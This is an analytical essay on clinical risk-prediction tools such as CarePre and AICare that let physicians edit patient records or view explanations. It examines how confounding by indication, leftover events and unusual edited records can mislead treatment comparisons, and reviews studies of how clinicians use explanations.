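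In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, 25 doctors training in intensive care thought aloud about sepsis cases while viewing displays that included predicted risks and treatment recommendations. Agreeing with the model often made them more confident, and when a recommendation surprised them, they sometimes came up with a new reason to follow it. One doctor rejected the model's suggestion that a patient needed no drugs to raise blood pressure. While arguing against it, the doctor thought of a possible diagnosis, kidney failure caused by liver disease, that supported giving the drugs.

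### A cardiologist edits a record in CarePre

In CarePre's evaluation, clinicians edited dated events. Jin and colleagues carried out two case studies, interviewed seven other physicians and gave all nine a questionnaire. They did not compare CarePre with a version without editing, or plant wrong predictions to test whether physicians would catch them.

In one case study, a cardiologist with more than 20 years' experience spent about two hours with the tool. A patient's record listed furosemide, metoprolol and regular insulin injections, and the model predicted a high risk of heart failure. The cardiologist found this plausible, since diabetes can lead to coronary disease and then to heart failure. He looked at the ten most similar patients, six of whom had developed heart failure, and said this gave him more confidence in the prediction.

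The doctor then added fentanyl, furosemide, insulin and metoprolol to the end of the record, and the predicted risks of heart failure and hypertensive disease both fell. When he removed every furosemide event, the predicted risk of heart failure rose considerably. Finally, he delayed all the insulin, and the risk rose further. Jin and colleagues write that the doctor verified that these predictions were correct.

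The physician could verify only that the new risks matched his expectations, because no patient had lived through the edited histories and there were no outcomes to compare them with. Jin and colleagues don't report that he committed to an expectation before each edit. This matters most for furosemide. When he removed the drug and the risk rose, he could reason that it treats the fluid build-up of heart failure. Mr Hale's physician saw the risk fall after the same edit, and she could reason that the prescription is a sign of heart failure. Since either result can be explained medically, neither is much of a test of the model.

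The treatment plan is hard to interpret because the cardiologist added four drugs at once, so the fall in risk doesn't show which of them the model responded to. CarePre's probabilities add up to one, so some other diagnosis must have become more likely, but Jin and colleagues don't say which. Their other case study, in which a pulmonologist removed heparin from a record, also relies on a doctor's agreement.

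The researchers interviewed three senior physicians separately and four pulmonologists as a group. Each session lasted about an hour and a half, starting with a half-hour demonstration. The ability to try out treatment plans was the most popular topic, and one cardiologist called it "cool and valuable". A pulmonologist suggested that junior doctors could use it to try out doses of insulin. But as Jin and colleagues describe the model, its input records only whether and when an event occurred, so the tool apparently can't represent a dose. The suggestion is good evidence that the pulmonologist liked CarePre, but it gives little reason to think the demonstration had made the tool's limits clear.

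Another remark suggests that some physicians would trust such a tool without testing it. A cardiologist who sees more than 50 patients a day and worries about making mistakes when tired would "love to trust the results" if they came from statistics on similar records. That is a reason to trust the model in general, but it doesn't help anyone tell a good prediction from a bad one, which is the purpose of editing.

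The questionnaire asked for ratings of usefulness and ease of use on a five-point scale, and ease of use was the main weakness. All the interviewees found CarePre more complex than the tools they used every day, and several called it overwhelming at first. They came to like it more with practice, but two would still have preferred a tool that simply printed a report. The cardiologist in the case study had two hours for one patient, while a doctor who sees 50 patients a day has only a few minutes for each.

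The physicians also doubted whether the tool would work as well on their own data. Those from China said their hospitals' records were much worse than the American records in MIMIC, because most were free text and many hospitals had only just started keeping electronic records. Others wanted data covering several years, regular updates as medicine changes, and a way to enter vital signs. In their earlier account of the tool, Jin and colleagues report a cardiologist's warning that comparing care plans is useful only if the predictions are accurate. Editing can help a physician spot an inaccurate model, but it can't make that model's predictions a sound basis for choosing a treatment.

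### Checking a prediction without changing the record

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* reports a stronger study, because it compared clinicians with and without the tool, AICare. But AICare doesn't let them edit records, and the researchers leave changing inputs such as laboratory results to future work. The study therefore tests only part of the designers' argument, that clinicians judge predictions better when they can check them interactively.

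The 16 participants came from kidney and obstetric departments at three hospital sites in China. They included two nurses, two medical students and an intern. Each assessed ten real cases, five with AICare and five with a static summary of the same data, and the researchers varied which came first. The kidney specialists judged whether patients on long-term dialysis would die within a year, and the obstetricians judged the risk of premature birth.

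| Measure | Static summary | AICare | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.71 | 16 |
| Mental workload (0 to 100) | 47.5 | 41.6 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 62.5% | 72.5% | 8 |
| Trust in AICare (1 to 7) | not applicable | 5.18 | 16 |

The rise in confidence (p = .018) and the fall in workload were statistically significant, meaning that differences this large would be unusual if AICare had no effect. The difference in accuracy was not significant (p = .619). The researchers analysed accuracy for only eight participants, all at one hospital. With five cases each, they made 29 correct judgements out of 40 with AICare and 25 without it, which is too small a sample to show whether AICare improves accuracy. The model alone was right on about 80% of that hospital's test cases, so clinicians using it were no more accurate than the model by itself.

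So clinicians became more confident but not measurably more accurate. The trust score of 5.18 is fairly high, but it is even harder to interpret because it could reflect calibrated trust or just that clinicians liked the display.

In screen recordings from 12 participants, the nine senior clinicians hovered over points on the risk curve more often than the three juniors did (2.13 times on average, against 0.60) and moved more often between a patient's history and current state (1.69 against 0.40). The researchers call this "adversarial verification", meaning that the seniors were testing the model's logic. Hovering is only a rough sign of such testing, since people may also hover because a chart is hard to read, and several participants found this one cluttered.

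Some of the difference between seniors and juniors may also be due to differences between doctors and nurses. The paper defines juniors as people with up to five years' experience, but it counts three juniors at a hospital where only one participant fit that definition. The other two seem to be nurses with 11 to 15 years' experience.

The interviews contain the best support for the designers. One chief physician noticed that AICare's written summary, which a language model produces, had flagged a digestive disease when the record's value for it was zero. She caught this real error because she could compare the summary with the data. Another chief physician lost trust when the model gave a high weight to cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, against conventional knowledge. That reaction reveals a fault in the model only if conventional knowledge is right about those patients. A third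 doctor, by contrast, wanted to check the literature when the model unexpectedly emphasized sodium and parathyroid hormone.

The researchers included cases that the model got wrong, to see how clinicians would deal with them. But they don't report accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions, so the results don't show whether the seniors' extra checking caught any of the model's mistakes.

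## The case that an edited record misleads about treatment

Jin and colleagues describe an imagined doctor who uses CarePre to compare a patient's predicted risks under several treatments and then chooses the best plan. The objection is that a risk model learns only which records tend to precede an outcome. A drug is in a record because a clinician thought the patient needed it, so the change in predicted risk when the drug is added mixes the drug's effect with the reason for prescribing it.

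### How a helpful drug can raise the predicted risk

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with the same disease, 200 with severe cases and 800 with mild ones. A drug cuts the risk of a bad outcome by a fifth in both groups, and doctors give it mostly to the patients with severe cases.

| | Treated patients | Bad outcomes if treated | Untreated patients | Bad outcomes if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
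| Severe | 160 | 64 (40%) | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| Mild | 80 | 3.2 (4%) | 720 | 36 (5%) |
| **All** | **240** | **67.2 (28%)** | **760** | **56 (7.4%)** |

Two thirds of the treated patients are severe cases, but only one in 19 of the untreated patients is. If the records don't show severity, a model that fits these data well will predict a risk of 28% for a treated patient and 7.4% for an untreated one. Both predictions are accurate for patients who have those records. But because of confounding by indication, a physician who adds the drug to an untreated patient's record will see the predicted risk almost quadruple, even though the drug would cut the patient's actual risk by a fifth.

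A model given each patient's severity would estimate the drug's effect correctly, because it would compare 40% with 50% among severe patients and 4% with 5% among the rest. Having severity for only some patients isn't enough. If the records identify half of the severe patients in both the treated and untreated groups, the predicted risk for the other 900 patients is still higher with the drug (22%) than without it (6.2%). Some of what clinicians know about severity, such as how ill a patient looks, may never be recorded as a coded event.

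Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, give an example from PREDICT, a set of equations for the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease that researchers developed with the records of more than 400,000 patients in New Zealand. PREDICT estimates an 11% risk for one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs. Changing the drug entry to "no" lowers the estimate to 8%, but that is no reason for her to stop taking the drugs. The most likely explanation is that past episodes of high blood pressure, which PREDICT leaves out, both led doctors to prescribe the drugs and raised the patients' risk. PREDICT isn't a deep-learning model, but van Geloven and colleagues argue that bigger data sets and more flexible methods won't solve the problem.

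The error can also make a patient look safer than she is. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. It gave patients with asthma a low risk because hospitals had often treated them intensively and they had done well. A physician who added asthma to a record would see the predicted risk of death fall. If the physician then sent the patient home, the patient would lose the treatment that had kept such patients' risk low.

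### The pulmonologist and the heparin

In Jin and colleagues' second case study, a pulmonologist with more than eight years' experience spent about an hour and a half with CarePre. The patient had pneumonia and was taking heparin and furosemide, and the predicted risk of lung disease was low. The doctor concluded that the treatment seemed effective and wondered which drug had contributed most. (This was already a claim about causes. A low risk could equally mean that the patient was never likely to develop those diseases.)

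According to CarePre's scores, heparin, which prevents blood clots, was a key reason for the low probability of obstructive chronic bronchitis, a long-term airway disease. The doctor doubted this because, as far as he knew, heparin had no direct effect on that disease. He wanted more information.

The doctor looked at similar patients and narrowed them to those whose records began with the same events. Of the eight who had taken heparin, one went on to have asthma, two had pneumonia, and five had no lung disease. The patients who had not taken heparin had obstructive chronic bronchitis, though Jin and colleagues don't report how many there were. The doctor said this confirmed that heparin can lower the risk of lung disease. It also reminded him of recent research on heparin for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which includes this kind of bronchitis. He then deleted every heparin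 event from the record, and the predicted risk rose considerably. Jin and colleagues describe this as further confirmation.

The doctor's first reaction was right, and what he saw afterwards gave him little reason to abandon it. The score and the result of the deletion came from the same model, and the similar patients came from MIMIC, as did the model's training data. If patients on heparin in MIMIC have less chronic bronchitis for some reason unrelated to the drug's effects, all three checks will agree and still mislead him about what the drug does.

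For example, hospitals give heparin to many patients with heart disease, so adding it may make a record look more like a heart patient's. CarePre's probabilities add up to one, so a higher probability of heart disease leaves less for bronchitis. Chronic bronchitis also takes years to develop, so patients who had it probably had it before anyone decided whether to give them heparin.

Heparin may nevertheless be good for the lungs. *Heparin, Low Molecular Weight Heparin, and Non-Anticoagulant Derivatives* reports that in earlier trials the drug improved lung function in patients with COPD, whether inhaled or injected. *Efficacy and safety of inhaled heparin* pools trials of the inhaled form and also finds a benefit, but cites an earlier analysis in which injected heparin raised the risk of bleeding. These trials tested heparin in people who already had the disease, so they don't support what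 the edit appeared to show, that heparin prevents the diagnosis. A physician who looked only at the predicted risks of lung disease would also have missed the risk of bleeding.

Another pulmonologist compared CarePre with a randomized trial. Doctors used to study one treatment at a time in trials, he said, whereas this tool could simulate a combination, "which is awesome". If a coin toss decided which of the 1,000 patients above got the drug, each group of 500 would contain about 100 severe patients and 400 mild ones. About 11.2% of the treated group and 14% of the untreated group would have a bad outcome, which is the true reduction of a fifth. But CarePre's model was trained on records in which doctors chose the treatments, and editing a copy of one record doesn't change how those treatments were assigned.

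A colleague of his compared CarePre's search for similar patients with propensity score matching, but thought the search was "much more advanced". Propensity score matching pairs treated patients with untreated ones who were about equally likely to get the treatment, judging by the recorded facts. CarePre's search looks for similar sequences of events and doesn't estimate a patient's chance of being treated. Neither method can account for differences between patients that aren't in the records.

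CarePre also has a view that compares similar patients with and without each treatment and highlights the statistically significant differences. A significance test guards only against differences that arise by chance, and the gap between 28% and 7.4% in the worked example would easily pass one.

### Deleting a test deletes the doctor's worry

Like treatments, test orders in the record reflect a clinician's judgement. A doctor who suspects a heart attack orders a troponin test, which detects damage to heart muscle. The order itself therefore helps to predict a heart attack before any result arrives.

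In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) asked how well a model could predict from clinicians' actions alone. They trained deep networks on data from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The networks received basic facts about the patient and the admission, plus the hospital's charges for the first day. The charges list the tests, drugs and services the patient received, but no test results or vital signs.

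| Outcome | AUC from first-day charges | AUC from full records (published benchmark) |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call these shortfalls modest, but the fuller records seem to add a good deal when predicting deaths. An AUC of 0.89 means ranking 11% of pairs of patients wrongly, compared with 5% for the benchmark, though the comparison is rough because the benchmark came from different hospitals. Still, a model can predict deaths fairly well without any measurements of the patient's body, so a high AUC is poor evidence that a model has learned physiology. This doubt applies especially to CarePre's model, because Jin and colleagues tested its accuracy using only diagnoses and treatments, which Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues class mostly as clinicians' actions.

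Suppose that in November 2025 Mr Hale's doctor also ordered a blood test for strain on the heart, and the result was normal. The physician now has less reason to worry about heart failure. But a model that receives only the order, and not the result, may raise his predicted risk, because doctors order this test when they suspect heart failure. If it does, deleting the order would lower the predicted risk, even though the test was reassuring and Mr Hale's heart hasn't changed. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues warn of a similar case, in which a test rules out a disease but the model still predicts a high risk because someone ordered the test. If the physician responds by ordering more tests, those orders may raise the predicted risk again.

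### The events that an edit leaves behind

Mr Hale's physician deleted amlodipine to check whether the model recognised it as a cause of swelling, so she wanted the rest of the record to stay the same. That edit doesn't show how he would be doing if nobody had prescribed amlodipine. By her account, he would then have had no swelling and no furosemide. With the invented weights used earlier, deleting amlodipine alone barely changed the risk, but deleting amlodipine, the swelling and furosemide lowers it to 18%, which matches the result of the furosemide edit only by coincidence. Even then the record is incomplete, because his blood pressure would probably have been higher without treatment.

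An edited history is temporally coherent if its later events fit the change to the earlier one. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025) give the example of a person with diabetes whose blood glucose level changes after they eat less carbohydrate. They recommend changing the input at one point in time, modelling the effect on the rest of the sequence, and then rerunning the predictor. They discuss changes that algorithms suggest, mostly to signals such as heart tracings, but the advice applies equally to a physician's edits. CarePre and RetainVis rerun the predictor without modelling how an edit would affect the rest of the record.

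Changing one entry in a record but leaving its consequences in place can even reverse the change's apparent effect. Van Geloven and colleagues discuss a study of more than 17 million adults in Britain, in which current smokers appeared less likely to die of covid-19 than non-smokers in a model that also included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause. Changing "smoker" to "non-smoker" while leaving a respiratory disease in the record compares the patient with people who have such a disease for another reason, perhaps a genetic one that makes covid-19 more dangerous. The study's researchers had warned against a causal reading, but French policy-makers almost left smokers out of measures to shield vulnerable people.

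Edits can also produce a record unlike those the model was trained on. Deleting Mr Hale's diabetes diagnosis leaves a man who has taken metformin since 2018 for no recorded reason. Metformin has other uses, so such patients exist, but there may be few in the training data. Other edits, such as moving the furosemide to years before the swelling, produce stranger histories. The tool displays the risk for these records as it would for any other, so the physician can't tell whether the new figure is a sensible response to the edit or a result of the model's poor fit to an unusual record.

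### Using edits only to examine the model

One reply is that physicians should use edits to learn how a model behaves, and never to choose a treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues mention that hospitals could similarly restrict prediction models in general to purposes such as psychological support and care planning. Restricting edits in this way answers the objection in principle, because an edit accurately shows how the model responds.

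A rule against using edited records to compare treatments would be hard to enforce. Both physicians whom Jin and colleagues consulted before building CarePre wanted to compare treatments. Preventing users from adding new treatments wouldn't be enough, because the pulmonologist found support for his conclusion about heparin by deleting a drug.

The restriction also makes the physician's checks harder than they look. With the 1,000 patients, an accurate model that has no data on severity predicts a higher risk when she adds the drug. If she expects the risk to fall because the drug works, she will mark the model as faulty and may reject a good prediction. She should instead imagine two patients whose records differ only in that one is taking the drug, and ask which she would expect to do worse. For furosemide and heart failure, many physicians would pick the patient who is taking it. Physicians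 are more used to asking whether a drug helps, and one looking at a row of saved treatment plans could easily answer that question instead.

### Keeping edited records plausible

A tool could also allow only edits that produce a realistic patient. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (Small, Clark and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that does something like this, and applies it to a model that predicts whether intensive care patients are ready for discharge. For a patient whom the model classes as not ready, the algorithm looks for a series of changes that would lead to a "ready" prediction, and keeps to regions where the data contain many similar patients. An editing tool could use the same measure to block an edit, or warn the user, when few real patients resemble the edited copy.

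This check would probably catch the furosemide that Mr Hale took years before his ankles swelled, but it wouldn't catch confounding by indication. Among the 1,000 patients, 240 take the drug and 760 don't, so records with and without it are both common, and the misleading edit passes. An edited record can also be common but fail to answer the physician's question. Plenty of patients have swollen ankles and don't take amlodipine, but Mr Hale's ankles wouldn't have swollen without it.

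Warning clinicians that an edited record is unusual seems better than blocking the edit, because some real patients have unusual records. Small and colleagues criticise an earlier method for overlooking people in sparse regions of the data, who are also the patients for whom a physician has most reason to question the model.

Generative event models, which predict each entry in a record from the ones before it, offer another way to detect unusual records. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *FlatASCEND*, measured how well one such model predicted the next entry, using a score called perplexity. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely entries. Their model scored 6.3 on intensive care records from the hospital where it was trained and 776 on records from 208 other hospitals, which is worse than the 220 it would have scored by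 treating all 220 kinds of entry as equally likely. The score rose mainly because diagnoses made up 18.1% of entries in the new records and only 1.5% in the old ones. Brief retraining on the new records lowered the score to 27.4.

A score like this could clearly warn a hospital that its records are unlike the training data. Deleting one event from a long record would change the score far less, so it might not give a physician much warning about her own edit.

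### Models that predict under intervention

The most direct reply is to replace the ordinary risk model with one designed for prediction under intervention. The ordinary model estimates $E[Y \mid X, A=a]$, the average outcome $Y$ among patients with recorded facts $X$ who got treatment $a$. Prediction under intervention estimates $E[Y(a) \mid X]$, the average outcome if all patients with those facts got treatment $a$. For the 1,000 patients, the ordinary model gives 28% with the drug and 7.4% without it. Prediction under intervention should give 11.2% and 14%, as in the imagined trial.

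Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, compared several ways of doing this, using records of 4 million patients from British general practices. They illustrate the results with Jane, an invented 65-year-old with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. Her ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease depends heavily on the method:

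| Method | Risk with blood pressure drugs | Risk without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 17.68% | 15.32% |
| Drug's effect taken from trials | 12.79% | 17.25% |
| The same, after her blood pressure falls to 120 | 11.05% | 14.96% |
| Drug's effect from trials, with her blood pressure before treatment | 13.01% | 17.54% |

The ordinary model makes the drugs look harmful, just as PREDICT does. The second method takes the drugs' effect from published trials instead of learning it from the records, and correctly shows that they lower risk. But when Jane returns three months later with lower blood pressure, this method counts the benefit twice, once for taking the drugs and once for the lower reading they produced. The last method avoids this by keeping her reading from before treatment.

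To handle larger numbers of treatments, Sperrin and colleagues calculate each treatment's effect from the risk factors it changes. If Jane lost five points of body mass index through diet, her cholesterol and blood pressure would also fall, and the calculation includes those changes. In their final version, the diet lowers her risk from 16.88% to 15.20%. This method supplies the middle step that Chukwu and colleagues call for.

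The approach depends on good estimates of each treatment's effect and on a correct diagram of how treatments, risk factors and disease affect one another. It also assumes that effects from trials carry over to the patients being assessed, and that two treatments that change a risk factor equally also change disease risk equally through it. Sperrin and colleagues mainly checked accuracy against outcomes they had adjusted with the same treatment effects they built into the models, so those checks can't test whether the effects are right. When they tried a method that didn't rely on those effects, their final model looked inaccurate. But that method also got the direction of treatment effects wrong, which they think was probably due to leftover confounding. They could not recover the drugs' effects from the records alone, even with millions of records.

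For blood pressure drugs and statins, which many trials have tested, this is a much better basis for treatment edits than an ordinary risk model. Sperrin and colleagues' example covers those two kinds of drug, changes in diet and exercise, and three risk factors. RetainEX has 1,400 codes, and nobody has trial evidence for every treatment among them, let alone every combination. A tool that met this standard would have to disable most of the treatment edits that CarePre allows.

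### Whether generative event models help

Models such as Delphi-2M can simulate a patient's future one event at a time, but this does not necessarily solve the problem of events left behind by an edit. Delphi-2M takes no prescriptions as input, and the diagnoses it does take can mislead as asthma did in the pneumonia model.

In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a model that includes treatments, trained on the intensive care records of 127,332 patients in Massachusetts. Its forecasts of 19 clinical outcomes were as accurate on average as those of the best of 144 conventional models (AUC 0.836 against 0.834). To simulate a treatment, the researchers wrote an order into the record and let the model generate what followed. For comparison, they also simulated futures in which the drugs under test were forbidden. Events generated after the order can respond to it, so the simulated future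 doesn't keep test results that the treatment would have changed.

Lyu and colleagues chose their checks of the model in advance. The model reproduced drugs' side effects, and an inert drug barely changed its forecasts. But for the measurements that doctors prescribe a drug to correct, a drug with the opposite effect moved the forecast in the same direction as the correct drug. This would be expected if the model treats a drug order as a sign of illness. The model makes this error even though it forecasts as well as any of its rivals, so accurate forecasting does not guarantee that a model can simulate treatment.

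Sainsbury and colleagues found a similar mixture when they inserted drugs into the records of intensive care patients, using 500 patients for each comparison. Of ten drug effects, the model got four right, including a rise in blood glucose after steroids. In two more it reproduced the circumstances in which doctors prescribe the drug, and in four it was wrong. One error was predicting a rise in glucose after insulin, which lowers glucose. Shuffling the order of each patient's earlier events roughly halved the predicted effect of steroids on glucose but left the insulin error almost unchanged. The insulin error therefore seems to come from a general pattern in the training data, where people with high glucose are given insulin, and to depend little on the individual patient.

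Other papers on such models are cautious about drawing conclusions about treatment. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) says that models without an explicit causal method are valuable for forecasting but not enough to support claims about interventions. According to *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), differences between simulated futures may reflect how doctors selected patients for treatment. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) simulates changes to a few facts about patients with covid-19 but leaves out the choice of drugs because the methods for simulating it and checking the results aren't settled.

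Simulating forwards also doesn't help much with edits to the past. If Mr Hale's physician deletes the amlodipine from 2023, a generative model could write a new history from that point on, but it would discard everything that happened to him afterwards, including facts unrelated to the drug. The physician wants to know about her patient as he is now, but the forecast would be for men who resembled him in September 2023.

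## The case for showing an explanation instead of asking for edits

Mr Hale's physician could have started to doubt the 31% without editing anything. An attribution explanation would list furosemide first, because it has the highest contribution score in his record, and seeing it there would be enough to make her suspicious. Editing his six events wouldn't take long either, but for a patient with 200 events, she might make a dozen edits before finding one that matters.

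People who prefer explanations think few clinicians have time to experiment with edits. *AI Triage in Primary Care*, a paper on software that helps general practices decide which patients are urgent, recommends explanations that add little work, such as a short list of the main reasons for treating a case as urgent. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) summarises earlier interviews in which clinicians valued importance scores for drawing their attention to particular facts, but worried that AI tools would add to their workload. Two of the physicians who tried CarePre would have preferred a printed report.

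However, scores rank entries by how much the model used them, so a list of the top few is good for spotting an entry that counts for too much but poor for spotting one that counts for too little. The top three reasons for Mr Hale's prediction don't include amlodipine, so a short list would give no hint of the fault that his physician found by deleting that drug.

Nobody seems to have directly compared clinicians who edit records with clinicians who read lists of reasons for the same predictions. The closest evidence comes from clinicians who compared several kinds of explanation, and from laypeople who had more or less control over the explanations they saw.

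### Thirty-nine clinicians compare three kinds of explanation

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, surveyed nurses and physicians from two American university health systems. Of the 62 who started, 39 finished, taking 48 minutes on average. The model they judged predicts whether a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. It is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, trained on 284,302 admissions. Its 55 inputs include vital signs and laboratory results, neither of which CarePre's model uses.

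Each participant assessed five synthetic patients, which the researchers had made by altering some values in real high-risk records to raise the risk further. For each patient, participants first ranked the five measurements they thought best showed the danger. They then saw three explanations, one at a time in random order. After each one, they could revise their ranking, and they rated how much it had increased their trust and understanding.

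The attribution explanation came from a method called integrated gradients, which compares the patient with a typical one (here, the median of 100 patients from the training data). The method moves all the measurements together, in small steps, from the typical values $b$ to the patient's own values $x$. At each step it works out how sensitive the prediction $f$ is to each measurement. The score for measurement $i$ is its average sensitivity multiplied by the difference between the two values:

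$$(x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(b + a(x-b))}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

If a patient's heart rate is 110, the typical rate is 80, and each extra beat between them adds an average of 0.2 percentage points of risk, heart rate scores 6 percentage points. The scores of all the measurements add up to the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the typical patient's. However, Brown and colleagues rescaled the scores for display, so a score of 4.5 shown to a participant was in standard deviations, not percentage points.

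For the counterfactual explanation, an algorithm replaced some of the patient's measurements with those of other patients, changing as few as possible to bring the risk below the 95th percentile. In one example it lowered the heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen supply, and raised the blood pressure. The rule-based explanation listed conditions that make a high-risk prediction very likely regardless of the other measurements. These conditions included raised lactate, extra oxygen, a breathing rate above 20 and a heart rate above 92.

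| Measure | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust in the prediction (−2 to +2) | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model (−2 to +2) | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Participant understood the explanation (−2 to +2) | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the ranking, per explanation | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Positive written comments | 15 of 24 | 4 of 23 | 5 of 25 |

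Attributions came first on every measure, and their lead in these ratings and ranking changes was statistically significant but small. After adjusting for differences between participants and cases, the estimated lead in trust was 0.17 points over counterfactuals and 0.21 over rules, on a scale where "neutral" and "agree somewhat" are one point apart. When participants rated each type again at the end of the survey, attributions still led on trust, but the lead was no longer statistically significant.

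The clinicians' preferences fit the case for a short list, since 30 of the 39 wanted only the top few measurements and their scores, not the complete set. But 18 (46%) wanted several types of explanation together, and 15 of those 18 included counterfactuals, as many as included attributions. So although most written comments on counterfactuals were negative, a fair number of clinicians would still like them alongside a list.

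The oxygen entry suggests one reason to show the list first. Staff give more oxygen to patients who are struggling to breathe, so a high score for oxygen makes sense as a sign of illness. But a counterfactual that shows a lower risk with less oxygen could look like advice to turn the oxygen down.

### Why higher trust ratings don't show calibrated trust

Participants knew that the model had identified all five patients as high risk, and a clinician on the research team had checked that all five looked high risk, so nobody saw a prediction they should have rejected. Suppose one explanation raises trust by 0.5 whether the prediction is right or wrong, while another raises it by 0.3 when the prediction is right and lowers it by 0.8 when it is wrong. The second is far better for calibrated trust, but the first gets the higher rating in a survey with only convincing cases.

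Researchers have to include some bad advice to tell such explanations apart. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021) describes a suitable design, in which clinicians choosing an antidepressant saw either no recommendation, the drug that five experts had scored highest, or the one they had scored lowest. Brown and colleagues used synthetic patients, so they had no later outcomes to check the predictions against. They warn that explanations can lead to worse decisions when the prediction is wrong.

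The trust ratings were also self-reports, and stated trust can be a poor guide to reliance. In *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* (2023), 380 laypeople set a rent for each of six flats, saw a recommended price and could then change their own. Neither importance scores nor counterfactuals significantly changed their stated trust. Counterfactuals brought people's final prices slightly closer to the recommendation, but only when it was lower than their first price. The supposed AI moved each person's first price up or down by a random 10 to 20%, so the extra reliance was unjustified.

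Ranking changes are better evidence in this respect, because Brown and colleagues recorded what participants did. But attributions had an advantage on this measure, because participants had to rank five measurements and the attribution display always contained at least five, each with a score. The counterfactuals contained 3.8 on average, without scores. There was also no correct ranking to compare with, so a change shows that the explanation influenced a clinician, but not that it improved her judgement.

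The more serious limit for the question of editing is that participants read counterfactuals made by an algorithm instead of making their own. Clinicians who dislike the algorithm's choice of which measurements to change might still find their own edits useful. The low ratings are therefore weak evidence against editing tools, but better evidence against a tool that shows only ready-made counterfactuals.

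Lists of reasons don't always persuade clinicians either. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) reports research by Pálfi and colleagues in which British general practitioners used an algorithm that estimates a patient's cancer risk. Adding a chart of how much each factor counted did not increase their trust in the algorithm or make them more likely to follow its advice.

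### A diabetes dashboard with both lists and edits

*Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) put lists and edits on the same screen three years before Brown and colleagues' survey. The researchers first showed four Slovenian health workers an existing display of importance scores. The workers found it too complex and wanted to see only the most important factors. The researchers then built a dashboard that predicts a patient's risk of type 2 diabetes from facts such as blood sugar, waist size and exercise. Its model is a logistic regression, which is much simpler than RetainEX and doesn't read a sequence of dated events.

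The dashboard showed importance scores and counterfactual recommendations, such as exercising for 30 minutes a day. It also included a patient summary that compared the patient's values with recommended ranges and with other patients. Users could edit certain values and see how the predicted risk changed.

Eleven people with backgrounds in nursing and patient care tried an early mock-up. Most liked being able to change values, but six failed a question about whether they could see what would happen if blood sugar fell below 6 from its current 7.5. The researchers blamed the mock-up's hard-to-find controls and added icons and tooltips to the next version. The tasks they describe for that version didn't include a similar question, so it isn't clear whether the additions solved the problem.

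Bhattacharya and colleagues then tested the working dashboard online with 45 health professionals and 51 people with diabetes. The professionals rated each part of it:

| Part of the dashboard | Would always trust it (of 45) | Always useful (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient summary | 31 | 35 |
| Basic information and risk chart | 30 | 27 |
| Importance scores | 29 | 30 |
| Counterfactual recommendations | 26 | 27 |
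| Risk over time | 23 | 22 |

Importance scores also beat counterfactual recommendations here, but only by three people on each measure. Some of the first 11 participants had complained that the recommendations were too general for an individual patient.

The patient summary was the most popular part, but it doesn't explain the model. It shows which of a patient's values are outside the recommended range, and it would look the same beside a different model. When the researchers asked the first 11 participants why the system predicted a high risk, all of them pointed to values outside that range. They may have been right about the patient, but a model can predict the same high risk based mostly on something else. Clinicians who ask for a short list of reasons may partly want a good summary of the patient, which is useful but doesn't help them find faults in the model.

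The dashboard study doesn't show whether lists are better than edits, because its users had both. Some of the first participants asked to be able to change values within the list of importance scores, and the researchers added this. In the interviews, one participant confused editing with treatment and wanted to lower a patient's blood sugar on the screen to show the patient "what will happen".

### Explanations that doctors skipped

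The case for a short list depends on clinicians reading it. In *Explainable recommendation*, Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2021) watched 16 doctors and pharmacists from British oncology departments think aloud while each decided whether to approve ten prescriptions. A mock-up advised them to confirm or reject each prescription, sometimes wrongly. It explained its advice in five ways: the factors or rules behind the particular recommendation, the system's general logic, a counterfactual, similar patients, and a confidence level.

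Many participants decided without reading the explanation properly. Some thought it was too long, repeated what they already knew or held up the task. One pharmacist wasn't interested because she didn't expect to learn anything new. Others misunderstood the explanation or looked only for evidence that supported their first opinion. The researchers reported only problems that occurred with all five kinds of explanation, so changing the format alone probably wouldn't fix them. Still, a clinician who skips a few lines of text is unlikely to spend several minutes editing a record.

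Eight other doctors then helped to design a better display. One didn't need to see how every fact affected the advice, because "five or six important ones should be enough". Another wanted only reasons with an influence of at least 15%. But the doctors also wanted ways to check the explanations, and one thought it would be useful to try different scenarios. In one example counterfactual, the system would have accepted a prescription, with 67% confidence, if the patient had smoked for 15 years and used hormonal contraceptives for 13. A doctor asked whether the system could ignore the contraceptives and explain again.

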